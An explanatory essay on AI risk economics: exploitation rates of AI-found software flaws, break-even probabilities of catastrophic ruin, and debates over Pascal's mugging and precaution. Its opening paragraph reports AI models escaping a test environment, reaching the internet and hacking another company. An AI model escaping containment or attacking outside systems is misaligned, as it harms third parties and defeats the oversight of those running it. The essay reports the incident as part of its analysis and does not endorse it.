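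AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also attack outside systems without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, as Small Wars Journal also reports. The incident resembles ordinary hacking in some ways, because people discovered it and the victim could close the gaps. It is not evidence that humans had permanently lost control.

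The incident weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, that organisations will give AI access to important systems only after it has proved reliable with less important ones. The models reached a real company's systems before anyone had decided to trust them with that access. *AI security policy* (2026), a working draft, adds that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk of a model misbehaving and causing serious damage.

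### AI is changing the internet's own record

Past losses may be a poor guide even to the internet's future losses. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), forecasters in July 2026 expected about 66,000 newly recorded software flaws for the year, partly because AI was finding more of them. The count was running more than 46% above their original forecast.

Attackers ignore most of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of new flaws, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. CyberScoop (2026) concludes that fears of more attacks from AI-discovered flaws are unfounded so far.

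That is reassuring about the typical flaw, but if the percentage of flaws exploited stops falling, the number exploited will grow with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. Losses might not double, because one widely exploited flaw can cost more than hundreds of others. But software maintainers have more to repair, and VulnCheck reports a growing "patch gap" for flaws discovered by AI.

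Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that Mythos "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and created risks for finance and critical infrastructure. Amodei has a commercial interest in the model seeming powerful, and VulnCheck's data don't yet show a wave of such attacks. But those data end in June, less than three months after Anthropic announced the model. AI may also help defenders enough to eventually reduce losses. Either way, the 0.5% of GDP figure describes a period when finding and exploiting a flaw usually required a skilled person.

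### What probability of ruin would cost as much?

A small chance of permanent ruin can be as costly, on average, as a moderate loss every year. Suppose a disaster would end all economic output forever. Economists usually discount future output, counting it at less than its full value. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with no growth, all future output is worth 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 times this year's GDP.

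The yearly chance of ruin whose expected cost equals a given yearly loss is then:

break-even chance = yearly loss as a share of GDP × discount rate

For a loss of 0.5% of GDP, this gives a yearly chance of ruin of 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.00015, or 0.015%. That is about one in 6,700 each year, or 1.5% over a century. With world output at $115 trillion, the yearly loss and the expected cost of ruin are both $575 billion.

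The answer depends on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Break-even chance per year | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.015% | 6,700 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| Discount rate of 1% | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| Output would have grown by 2% a year | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| Yearly loss of 5% of GDP | 0.15% | 670 |
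| Disaster halves output for ten years | 0.12% | 850 |

The last row is close to Bostrom's minimum for the devastation of civilisation, which is a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting more than a decade, or the death of 15% of the world's people.

The calculation leaves out the value of the lives lost. If each of eight billion deaths were valued at $13 million, the figure American regulators use, the break-even chance of extinction would fall to about 1 in 180,000 a year, though most countries use lower values.

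Forecasters disagree about whether the annual risk from AI is above or below the original 0.015%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tournament in late 2022 in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over the years, these are about 0.04% and 0.005% a year. Using these probabilities in the original calculation gives expected costs of 1.3% and 0.16% of GDP, one well above the 0.5% and the other well below it. Economic ruin could also happen without extinction, so its probability should be higher than that of extinction.

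A government can't tell from a break-even chance which precautions to take. A rule that costs 0.1% of GDP a year is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of ruin by at least 0.003 percentage points, without creating new dangers or delaying benefits worth more than it saves.

### Do tiny probabilities justify any precaution?

The obvious objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. In an extreme version, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Someone who wants to ban AI could likewise make a ban look worthwhile by describing a terrible enough disaster.

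Limiting the loss removes much of this problem. If ruin costs 33 years of output, a yearly chance of one in a billion has an expected cost of about $3.8 million a year for the whole world, which would not justify any drastic policy. The problem returns if one counts everyone who might live in the distant future, because the loss then has no obvious limit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that cost-benefit calculations with infinities tend to lead to absurd conclusions.

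Freitas-Groff argues that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because several reference classes give probabilities of a few per cent. But these estimates depend on the choice of class, and a forecaster's past success can't show whether a very small probability is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who always gave the true figure. If the real chance of a disaster were one in a million, the first forecaster would overstate its expected cost by a factor of 10,000.

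For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates. They call catastrophic loss of control "speculative", because its true probability may be zero. The AI Futures Project objects to giving a risk low priority because it is speculative in this sense. An uncertain risk still has an expected cost. If there is a 90% chance that the danger is imaginary and a 10% chance that it amounts to 0.15% a year, the average is 0.015%. The uncertainty also makes research more valuable, because learning which is true could save a great deal of money or prevent a disaster.

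Backups, early warning systems and DNA screening are useful whatever the risk from AI, because they would also help against ordinary criminals and natural disease. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because nobody can foresee all of AI's effects, and say they never meant to imply that adapting would be easy.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them, cautiously, because this would make defences more widely available and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. But they accept that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government deciding whether to allow a release therefore needs some idea of how likely that danger is, even if it can't defend a precise number.
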